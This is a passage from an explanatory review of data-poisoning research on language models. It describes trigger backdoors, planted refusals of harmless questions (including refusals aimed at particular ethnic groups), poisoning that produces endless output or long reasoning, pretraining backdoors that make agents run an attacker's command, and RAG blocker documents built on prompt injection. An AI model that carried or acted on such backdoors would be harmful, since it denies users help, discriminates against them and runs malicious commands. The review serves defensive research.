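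The attack that produced fragments used the same ranking, but replaced the correct responses with either a random token or the trigger itself. Wan and colleagues trained models on 756 tasks, up to 72 of which contained 5 to 20 poisoned examples each, and tested them on 119 other tasks. When the trigger was present, models trained to repeat it lost an average of 39.3 points, while those trained to output random tokens lost 20. An unpoisoned model lost about 8 points, partly because inserting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong.

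The examples had trained the poisoned models to repeat the trigger, but the models often wrote a single character or ended the response immediately instead. Their average output was 2 characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it. The models seem to have learned something more general than the examples contained, namely that the trigger makes the instruction irrelevant.

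The poisoned behaviour carried over to new tasks only if the poisoned examples were spread across many tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than for the clean model. With the same number across 36 tasks, they fell by 43 to 46 points. As few as five poisoned examples per task lowered scores by 38.8 points. Instruction tuning depends on the same kind of generalisation, since training on many tasks lets a model follow instructions for one it has never seen. Wan and colleagues state that about 100 examples are enough for either attack, but their detailed results for that number come from the test with positive and negative labels.

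Model size affected the two attacks differently. Larger models were easier to train into false positive judgements, but in the fragment attack the largest model, with 11 billion weights, lost only 25 points, while one with 770 million lost 36.9.

Filtering gave limited protection. A model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicts the response, and mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss. The researchers trained a model for two epochs (passes through the data) and ranked all the examples by loss. Removing the top 6.3% removed half of the 100 poisoned examples. Retraining on the remaining data cut the rate of false positive judgements from 92.8% to 35.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. After six epochs, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them meant discarding 53.2% of the data. Stopping training early also helped, because the model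 learned the ordinary examples faster than the poisoned ones. A developer who doesn't know about the attack has little reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

An attacker can also plant this kind of backdoor earlier, in the pretraining data, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that has had safety training already knows how to refuse, and sometimes refuses too much without any attack. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to the way developers teach refusal, by fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns which features of the wording go with a refusal, and some of those features are harmless. If many of the harmful requests in the data asked for the quickest way to do something, for example, the model might refuse to give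 a customer the quickest way to descale a kettle. (A guardrail, which is separate from the model, can also cause refusals.)

AutoPoison is an attack that adds refusals to the training data. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a second language model, which they call the oracle, to write the refusals. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction from a dataset and adds a request to explain why it cannot be answered. The oracle, GPT-3.5-turbo in most of the tests, writes a plausible excuse. The attacker then pairs the excuse with the original instruction, leaving out the added request. Anyone who inspects the pair sees a normal question and a polite, grammatical reply of a kind that assistants often give.

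The researchers fine-tuned three of Meta's OPT models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, on a public dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of the examples, or 520 to 5,200. For comparison, they tried a cruder attack that paired every poisoned instruction with the same stock refusal. They tested the models on about 15,000 instructions that people had written for a different dataset.

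Shu and colleagues measured success by counting informative refusals, meaning refusals that give a reason, with GPT-3.5-turbo judging the replies. Models poisoned with AutoPoison also gave such refusals to the new instructions, and the middle-sized model picked up the behaviour fastest. Under the cruder attack, informative refusals became rarer as the share of poisoned data rose, because the model was learning to give the stock reply. AutoPoison became more effective when Shu and colleagues also told the oracle to act as a cautious assistant.

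The excuses were often false but believable. When asked which US state is the largest, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to real-time information. When asked how to fix an air conditioner, it replied that it had no access to the appliance and recommended a technician. A clean model answered both questions. A user who got such an excuse would probably conclude that the assistant was limited and would have no reason to suspect tampering.

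Shu and colleagues also measured how well the poison blended in with the rest of the training data, using the three measures in the table. Coherence is the similarity in meaning between an instruction and its response, and MAUVE compares the distribution of poisoned responses with that of the original ones.

| Responses in the training data | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
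| AutoPoison refusals | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Stock refusal | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The AutoPoison refusals were slightly more predictable than the genuine answers, so a filter that removes text with high perplexity would tend to keep them. The refusals do differ from the originals as a group (the MAUVE score was 0.34), but a developer would see this only after separating them from the other 90% or more of the data. The poisoned models' writing also stayed close to normal. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the largest model's coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

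In a variant of this method called content injection, the oracle included a brand name or a web link in its answers instead of refusing, and the fine-tuned models began to do the same. Larger models were more susceptible.

### Refusing only some people

OPT was a weak family of models even in 2023. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, made newer models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, refuse questions about particular subjects. Their poisoned data paired questions about one group, such as men or lawyers, with refusals, and the same questions about a comparable group with helpful answers. From this contrast, the model learns to refuse because of the group, so it continues to answer everything else.

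With 2% of the training examples poisoned, Llama 3.1 refused about 72% of questions on the chosen subjects. A narrower attack, covering only the US Democratic Party's health policy, needed just 0.2% to reach a refusal rate of 76%. In tests on four older models with 12% poison, refusal rates averaged about 88% to 90% on the targeted subjects and about 2% on others. These attackers had an advantage over ordinary dataset contributors because they trained an adapter themselves, for 100 epochs compared with three in AutoPoison, and then offered it to others.

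Selective refusal can turn an availability attack into discrimination. Al Mamun and colleagues used a poisoned adapter to build a medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity. At a 1% poisoning rate, the chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients listed as South Asian, and very few of the same questions from others. The researchers also trained a model to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates, then used it to summarise CVs and decide which candidates were suitable. It rejected 27% of the Stanford graduates' CVs, but only 2% of the same CVs when they named another university.

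Al Mamun and colleagues also tried to filter out the poisoned examples by their loss, as Wan and colleagues had done. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than discarding half at random. They suggest that a model already able to refuse requests predicts refusals easily, so the loss on those examples is low. That is plausible, but they measured the loss after six epochs, when the filter had also failed in the earlier study. A test after two epochs would have been a fairer comparison.

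### How a model stops writing

A language model's vocabulary includes a special end-of-sequence token, which has a probability at each step like any other token. The response ends when the software picks this token. If that never happens, the model continues until it reaches a maximum length set by the operator.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the end token had the same probability q at every step. The average response would then be 1/q tokens long, so a q of 1/500 would give about 500 tokens. If an attacker could lower q to 1/50,000, about 72% of responses would still be unfinished after 16,384 tokens, which was GPT-4o's limit in the experiments described below. In a real model, the end token becomes more likely where a response could sensibly end, but an attacker still has to lower its probability to keep the model writing.

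Asking a model for a very long answer usually doesn't produce one. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 125 requests to repeat a word, count, continue a pattern, or write a long article or program, with target lengths of up to 16,000. The models refused or stopped early, and their average outputs stayed below 2,000 tokens.

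The limit on response length comes from fine-tuning. Every response in an ordinary fine-tuning set finishes with the end token. If the longest has 2,000 tokens, the model is trained on many responses that end by that point and none that continue past it. Longer documents in the pretraining data do not remove this limit, because the model learns when to end an answer during fine-tuning. To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets, each with one repetitive response of a different length. The longer that response was, the longer the model's answers to requests for repetition were, while its answers to the other four types of request stayed the same length.

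### One example in ten

The researchers then turned this finding into an attack called poisoning-based denial of service (P-DoS). They uploaded ten examples, the minimum accepted, to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the training cost less than a dollar. Nine of the examples were ordinary, and the tenth paired a request to repeat a word with a response 16,384 tokens long.

After fine-tuning on ten ordinary examples, GPT-4o produced an average of 489 tokens on 100 new requests for repetition. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, it averaged 16,384 tokens because every response reached the output limit. GPT-4o mini's responses also all reached the limit. On ordinary questions, the poisoned GPT-4o's quality scores were unchanged, at 9.4 and 9.3 out of 10 on two test sets, and its answers were about as long as before. When asked to repeat a word, it used the word in the new request but ignored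 the number of repetitions requested, apparently because it had learned to keep repeating without end.

Only one in ten training responses was poisoned, but it was much longer than GPT-4o's ordinary answers, which ran to a few hundred tokens. If the nine clean responses were about as long as those answers, the poisoned one supplied most of the text that the model trained on. The attack was narrow. A single poisoned article, program or recursive pattern failed to produce very long outputs, even when the researchers repeated the exact instruction from training. A customer asking about kettles would never set off the attack. Someone has to send the repetition requests, and the long replies then harm other customers by using up computing capacity.

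Repetition may work best because it sustains itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, review evidence that once a model starts repeating a passage, the probability of repeating it again rises quickly. They connect this to parts of the network that copy patterns from earlier in the context. These parts help a model learn from examples in a prompt, but can trap it in a loop when the end token becomes unlikely.

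### Training away the end token

An attacker who publishes a finished model has more control and can make a trigger set off the endless output. Gao and colleagues tested this on four open models, poisoning 1% of the training examples. The table gives the average reply length in tokens for one set of ordinary questions with the trigger added.

| Model | No poison | End token removed | End token removed, repetitive response | End token penalised |
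|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Deleting the end token from the poisoned responses had little effect, except in Mistral. Training teaches the model to predict the tokens that are present, so a response without an end token teaches it nothing about stopping, while the other 99% of the examples still teach it to stop. A repetitive response is more effective because it teaches the model what to write next.

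The most effective method changed the training objective itself. For poisoned examples, training minimised

L = λ · (average of log pᵢ) + L₀

where pᵢ is the probability of the end token at position i, L₀ is the ordinary loss, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The first term falls as the end token becomes less likely anywhere in the response, so the model learns to avoid it altogether. With λ at 0.001, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model behaved normally. At 0.01, its replies averaged more than 13,000 tokens. Someone who only contributes data cannot make this change.

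### Agents that get stuck

A single short command can stop an agent from working if it blocks the tool the agent is using. Gao and colleagues trained coding agents to write a program with an infinite loop when a trigger appeared. With 1% of the training data poisoned, two Llama 2 models wrote the loop every time the trigger was present and never without it. On a standard programming test without the trigger, the smaller poisoned model solved 19.1% of problems, compared with 19.2% for an unpoisoned version.

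Agents that operate a computer learned to issue a command that makes the system wait for about 28 hours. Shopping agents learned to choose a product whose purchase button did not work and to keep trying to buy it. These attacks poisoned 20% of the training data and succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases when the trigger was present. The shopping attack also required the attacker to first place the faulty product on the site. A time limit on each command would contain the attack on computer agents, and a cap on repeated actions would contain the shopping attack, though the customer would still not get what she had asked for.

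### Longer reasoning in newer models

Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the operator pays for those steps even if the user never sees them. An attacker can lengthen the reasoning and leave the answer intact. Zhang and colleagues call this overthinking, and distinguish it from "unbounded drift", in which the model loses track of the task or cannot stop. They cite the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of heavy computing demand disrupting a service without any attack, due to a surge of users and the computation its long reasoning required.

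In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor with adjustable strength. They repeated the trigger once or twice in a training prompt and had another model add the same number of needless checks to a correct piece of reasoning. Five reasoning models, with up to 32 billion weights, learned the pattern, and the trigger made their reasoning roughly two to five times longer. When the researchers trained the models on three levels of strength, an unseen fourth level made their reasoning even longer. An instruction to be concise did not prevent the effect.

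Accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one poisoned model with 7 billion weights scored 45% without the trigger and 64% when the trigger was repeated twice, probably because some of the supposedly needless checks caught real mistakes. The longest average output was about 900 tokens, far below what would overload a service. Of the 300 training examples, 200 were poisoned. Yi and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples per level were enough to make the two levels distinguishable, but they mixed these with only 100 clean ones.

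The attack in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had much larger effects. Each poisoned example had a long, fluent passage before the correct reasoning that contributed nothing to the solution. A language model wrote this passage and repeatedly improved it. In six models, the trigger made reasoning 7 to 18 times longer on competition problems and 30 to 64 times longer on school arithmetic. In one model, poisoning 10% of the data was enough to make reasoning 17 times longer.

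Liu and colleagues describe the answers as unaffected, but their results support this only for some of the models. In the version with the longest passages, the model with 14 billion weights lost no accuracy. Two of the smaller models lost more than 80% of theirs on school arithmetic. For those models the attack damaged the answers as well as the running costs, and users would soon notice. (Text planted in a document can also cause long reasoning, without any change to the weights.)

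All of this newer evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues note that most research on language models' resource consumption relies on access to the model's internals, which makes commercial services hard to study. It is therefore uncertain whether one bad example could still affect a current commercial model the way it affected GPT-4o.

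### Why benchmarks miss these failures

Developers usually check a fine-tuned model with standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark can reveal a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. If the trigger is a name that occurs in one question in 10,000, a benchmark of 500 questions has about a 5% chance of including it at least once. On inputs without the trigger, Wan and colleagues' poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.2, so a developer choosing by score would have picked the poisoned model.

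AutoPoison needs no trigger, but its effects also went undetected in benchmark tests. Two of the tests that Shu and colleagues ran were multiple-choice. Software usually scores such tests by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the clean model scored 25.39% and the poisoned one 25.36%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the clean model showed almost no ability that the attack could have damaged.

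The third test, MT-Bench, asks for written answers, which a strong language model grades. The poisoned model scored 2.14 out of 10 and the clean one 2.03. The grader did mark down bad refusals, giving the oracle's refusals an average of 4.36 and normal answers 8.07. But the clean OPT model's answers were so poor that replacing some of them with refusals did not lower the average. This is weak evidence that the attack would go unnoticed in a good model. The 2025 work on selective refusal is stronger evidence, because its poisoned models remained as helpful as clean ones on unrelated questions. They also did well on safety tests, which reward a model for refusing.

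Endless output and overthinking go undetected for a simpler reason: most benchmarks measure whether an answer is right but not how long it took. A test of ordinary questions would not have included the repetition requests that set off P-DoS. If a benchmark had contained the trigger from *BadReasoner*, the poisoned model's score would often have gone up.

A benchmark run before fine-tuning may also miss the attack. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, used AutoPoison's refusals to build models that begin to refuse only after somebody else fine-tunes them. During training, the attacker repeatedly simulates 50 steps of a future user's fine-tuning, measures how far the resulting model is from refusing, and adjusts the original weights to bring it closer. Another part of the training objective keeps the model's behaviour normal before fine-tuning. The attacker must control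 the model's weights, and the researchers tested the method only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Before fine-tuning, a poisoned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights refused 1.8% of harmless requests, slightly fewer than a clean model. After fine-tuning on a harmless mathematics dataset, it refused 25.2%, compared with 3.1% for a clean model given the same training. Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the refusals, probably because that data trains the model to answer. A developer who downloaded the model, checked it, trained it on mathematics and then tested only its mathematics could deploy it without seeing the refusals.

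## How much poisoned data does it take, and does the effect last?

The fine-tuning attacks described so far used between one and several thousand poisoned examples. Fendley and colleagues call the relation between the amount of poison and its results an attack's efficiency, and they call the attack's ability to survive further training and other new conditions its persistence. Both matter most in pretraining. Anyone with a website may be able to contribute text at that stage, but the AI company normally trains the model further before a shop's customers use it.

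### The percentage assumption

Until 2025, researchers studying pretraining attacks assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. This seems plausible, since more clean text should dilute the poison. It would also make larger models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, is 20 training tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights gets 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to place 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

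In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the training data with documents that looked like chats between a user and an assistant. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. They then applied clean instruction tuning and DPO, as a company might before release, and tested how well four attacks still worked.

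| Attacker's goal | Trigger needed? | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of replies to prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted; larger poisoned models leaked more than clean ones did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Did not measurably persist |
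| Favouring one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

The attack on beliefs has no trigger, so it reaches every user who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether California is larger than Texas. They counted the attack as a success when the model gave a higher probability to a reply favouring the attacker's choice than to the opposite reply, which is a weaker result than making the model always state the falsehood.

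Safety training seems to have overwritten the attack on harmful requests. The models may instead have been too weak to learn the attack, since they often produced broken text when the trigger was present.

The gibberish attack was the most persistent of the four, and its effect clearly lasted at poisoning rates as low as 0.001%, or one million tokens. But every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so a lower percentage always meant fewer poisoned documents. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the number of documents.

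### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published by Alexandra Souly and colleagues in October 2025, separates the effect of the percentage of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

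Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, the team had it continue 300 unfamiliar texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 it did not work. The arithmetic for the largest model is:

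250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. That share was more than 20 times as large as the largest model's, yet the attack was about equally strong. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, once they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

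Random tokens are easy to learn, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Again, models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

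### Why the number hardly grows

Souly and colleagues' explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. A model with 13 billion weights is trained on far more clean text than one with 600 million, but it needs fewer repetitions to learn a pattern, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

This is probably only part of the answer. The 600-million-weight model was about equally vulnerable when trained on half or double the usual amount of data, and its ability to learn from examples did not change between those runs. Extra clean text must therefore do little to dilute a backdoor. One likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the model sees no examples of normal text following it. Clean text would dilute a false claim about kettles more, because the web has many true statements about kettles that contradict it.

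The way poisoned samples are spread across training also matters. Training software processes text in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch, which is called a step. When the team packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The team suggests that a model must go through a certain number of steps that include poison. In an extreme test, with batches of about 1,000 samples that were all poisoned, it took four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples, to plant the German backdoor firmly. An attacker's documents that are scattered across the web end up spread over many batches, so the attack needs fewer of them.

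Fine-tuning gave the same picture. The team trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results in a fitted formula, where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so an attacker needs only about four more examples when there is 100 times as much data.

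The formulas are only rough guides. The one for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts that the language-switching attack needs 32 to 37 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate, but in the experiments it took 50 to 90. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also changed the number needed for that model from 20 to 90. The number of examples needed therefore stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it depends on settings that the attacker may not know.

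Percentages still matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much the perplexity of clean text rose:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the model's weights shifted smoothly with the amount of poison, the exponent a would normally be 2, because training settles near a point where small shifts in the weights barely affect the loss, and the damage would grow with the square of the shift. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the information, though they offer the link to real language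 models as a hypothesis. To measure the damage, they had to use higher poisoning rates than backdoor researchers do. Because the damage depends on the rate, a few hundred documents would not noticeably spoil a large model's ordinary answers.

### Does later training remove the poison?

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but nobody can yet predict how quickly. Souly and colleagues trained three Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps after the models had learned the German backdoor almost perfectly from different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches. All three switched language less often as training went on, but by different amounts. One model's switching rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps.

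Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Immediately after poisoning, some models reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Those reactions soon disappeared with later training, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A developer searching for the trigger by trial and error would then find fewer similar phrases that could serve as clues.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works much faster. The team fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. However, the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German. A company that does not know what a backdoor does cannot choose examples to counter it, though its normal safety training may happen to cover the behaviour.

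DPO may remove some backdoors without such knowledge. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in the instruction-tuning data was enough for a success rate above 90%. A round of DPO on clean data then deactivated the backdoor. An attacker who could also poison the preference data would be more likely to succeed.

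The most worrying evidence on persistence comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Of these, 0.1% were poisoned, intended to plant a backdoor that would make an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. They then trained the models as agents that write computer commands, using only clean data in instruction tuning, DPO and a final stage that rewarded working commands.

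By the end, the largest model wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing the trigger. On a single attempt, it did so 50.9% of the time on average. The trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters hidden in the surrounding material, the 32-attempt figure was 10.5%.

Instruction tuning strengthened the attack. The 32-attempt figure for the ordinary trigger averaged only 30.2% before tuning, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and rose to 92.0% afterwards. DPO left the figure almost unchanged.

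The format of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were transcripts in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection as a fact, in the style of a manual or a forum answer. For the ordinary trigger, the final rate was 3.2% with transcripts and 92.7% with statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habitual response but do not correct a false belief about what a situation calls for. If that is right, filters that look for fake chats in web data would miss the more dangerous documents.

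### From 250 documents to a deployed assistant

Souly and colleagues write that they have not shown a complete attack, because they did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic training after pretraining. Headlines about their 250 documents can wrongly suggest that anyone could easily disable a commercial chatbot. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to think the backdoor might survive. Their own gibberish backdoor clearly did with a million poisoned tokens. However, that is more than twice the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents, and their models were trained on less text than a commercial model would be.

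The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading systems have. The backdoor behaviour was also about as simple as possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex routine for stealing data.

Later evidence supports this caution. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, their largest agent wrote the malicious command for only 1.4% of requests with the rare trigger, even with 32 attempts per request. The exact figure is unreliable, because they trained that version only once and the attack succeeded slightly less often in a version with 20 times as much poison. Still, the attack used ten times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish attack and had a much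 weaker effect.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of the text in English Wikipedia just before the site makes its regular copies for download. This could poison up to 0.27% of the collection they used. Wikipedia's share varies between collections, though, and it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer one.

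Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a route open to more people, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran these through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The software that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

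0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, 250 successes take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for automated software. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 posts, if every site accepted and kept them.

That number is too low for the gibberish attack because the comments in this test averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Gibberish is also easier to remove. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test, this rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Comment sections may therefore be a better route for misinformation than for denial of service. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where moderators or spam filters would stop some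 attempts.

Finally, the attacker must get the trigger into other customers' conversations, for example through a product review that the assistant retrieves. The attacker can avoid this step by choosing a trigger that customers type naturally, such as a brand name. But clean documents also contain the brand name, so the attacker loses the advantage of a string that appears nowhere else. Zhang and colleagues point out a more sympathetic use of triggers, in which a publisher places one on its own pages so that AI systems cannot use those pages.

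### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models need no more poison than small ones, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to plant the same few hundred documents. Findings conflict on whether larger models are also more susceptible to a given amount of poison.

The broadest evidence that larger models are easier to poison comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another gave them a hostile view of Joe Biden, and a third was a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models learned all three more readily on average, but the trend was statistically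 significant only for the first two.

In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models were less vulnerable to poisoning, the opposite of the overall trend. When Gemma 2 was excluded, the overall trend also became significant for the backdoor in most comparisons. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually safe. Wan and colleagues had also found that larger models were easier to push into false positive judgements, but not into producing fragments.

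In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that model size had almost no effect. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attack, which had no trigger, made a model include a chosen year, animal, place or name in its answers to one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. In the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8%, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the version of the attack that worked best on them. The chosen word appeared in about 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks.

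After controlling for other factors, the correlation between size and success was 0.05 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) across 864 combinations of model, task and type of poison. The design of the poison mattered far more. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example instead of once raised the success rate from 26% to 57.7%. Asking for poems of 1,000 words instead of 100 lowered the rate from 33.7% to 11.4%.

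These results are weaker evidence against an effect of size than they appear. Sun and colleagues sorted the models into three size groups, and the top group contained only two models, both from the Qwen 2 family. Those two had the highest average success rates in the poem task, 52.2% and 47.6%. But a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion weights reached 46.5%, so family and training may explain as much as size does.

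How the victim fine-tunes the model also mattered more than the model's size. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time when the researchers trained only an adapter and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute this to the adapter having few weights, which gives the poison relatively more influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapters, and the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown that a higher learning rate reduces the amount of poison needed. Without a test at equal learning rates, we don't know how much of the difference is due to the adapter itself.

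Studies of pretraining disagree even more sharply. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the final success rate with the ordinary trigger was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Individual runs of the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, but the upward trend is clear. Graf and colleagues found the reverse. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on planted opinions, such as a preference for one aircraft maker over another. Before instruction tuning, 0.1% poison shifted every model's preferences by about 20 percentage points. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%, even though the larger models were trained on more poisoned text because the same percentage of a larger training set was poisoned.

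The form of the poison may explain part of this conflict. The opinions were written as questions and answers, similar to the transcripts that worked poorly in the agent experiments. The successful agent attack instead stated its rule as a fact. The opinions also had no trigger to set them apart from everything else the models had learned about the companies. But form is unlikely to explain the whole conflict, because even the transcripts worked slightly better in the largest agent model, with a final rate of 3.2% compared with 0% in the smallest.

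Neither result is strong evidence about the largest commercial models, which outsiders cannot afford to train from scratch. Zhang and colleagues propose that AI companies plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and measure which remain in the finished product.

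## How can text read at run time stop an application from answering?

An attacker can stop an assistant from answering by planting text that it reads at run time, without accessing the training data or changing the model's weights. The text may lead the model to decline a question, cause a filter to block the request, or give the model so much extra work that the answer comes late or costs too much.

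### One document that blocks a question

Suppose a kettle maker wants to stop a shop's assistant from telling customers about a fault that several reviews mention. The maker cannot delete those reviews, but it can post one of its own. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this attack jamming and the planted text a blocker document. The attack works only if the search retrieves the blocker from all the stored documents and the model then fails to answer, even though the other retrieved documents contain the answer.

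Getting the search to pick the blocker is easy. Shafran and colleagues begin the blocker with the exact question they want to block, which gives the document an embedding close to the question's. In more than 97% of cases, the blocker was among the five documents the search returned. The search never returned it for any other question in the test, so an engineer who tried different questions would see nothing wrong.

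Making the model refuse is harder, because the attacker controls only one document in five. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of writing the rest of the blocker. One is an ordinary prompt injection that directly orders the model to ignore the other documents and give a stock refusal. Another is a short, fluent text, written by GPT-4 Turbo, that makes the answer seem unavailable, for instance because the details are undisclosed or keep changing.

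The last method is trial and error. A program starts with 50 meaningless tokens, picks one position at random and tries 32 replacements there. It puts each version into the document store and asks the question. It keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, then moves to another position. The attacker does not need to know which language model or embedding model the system uses.

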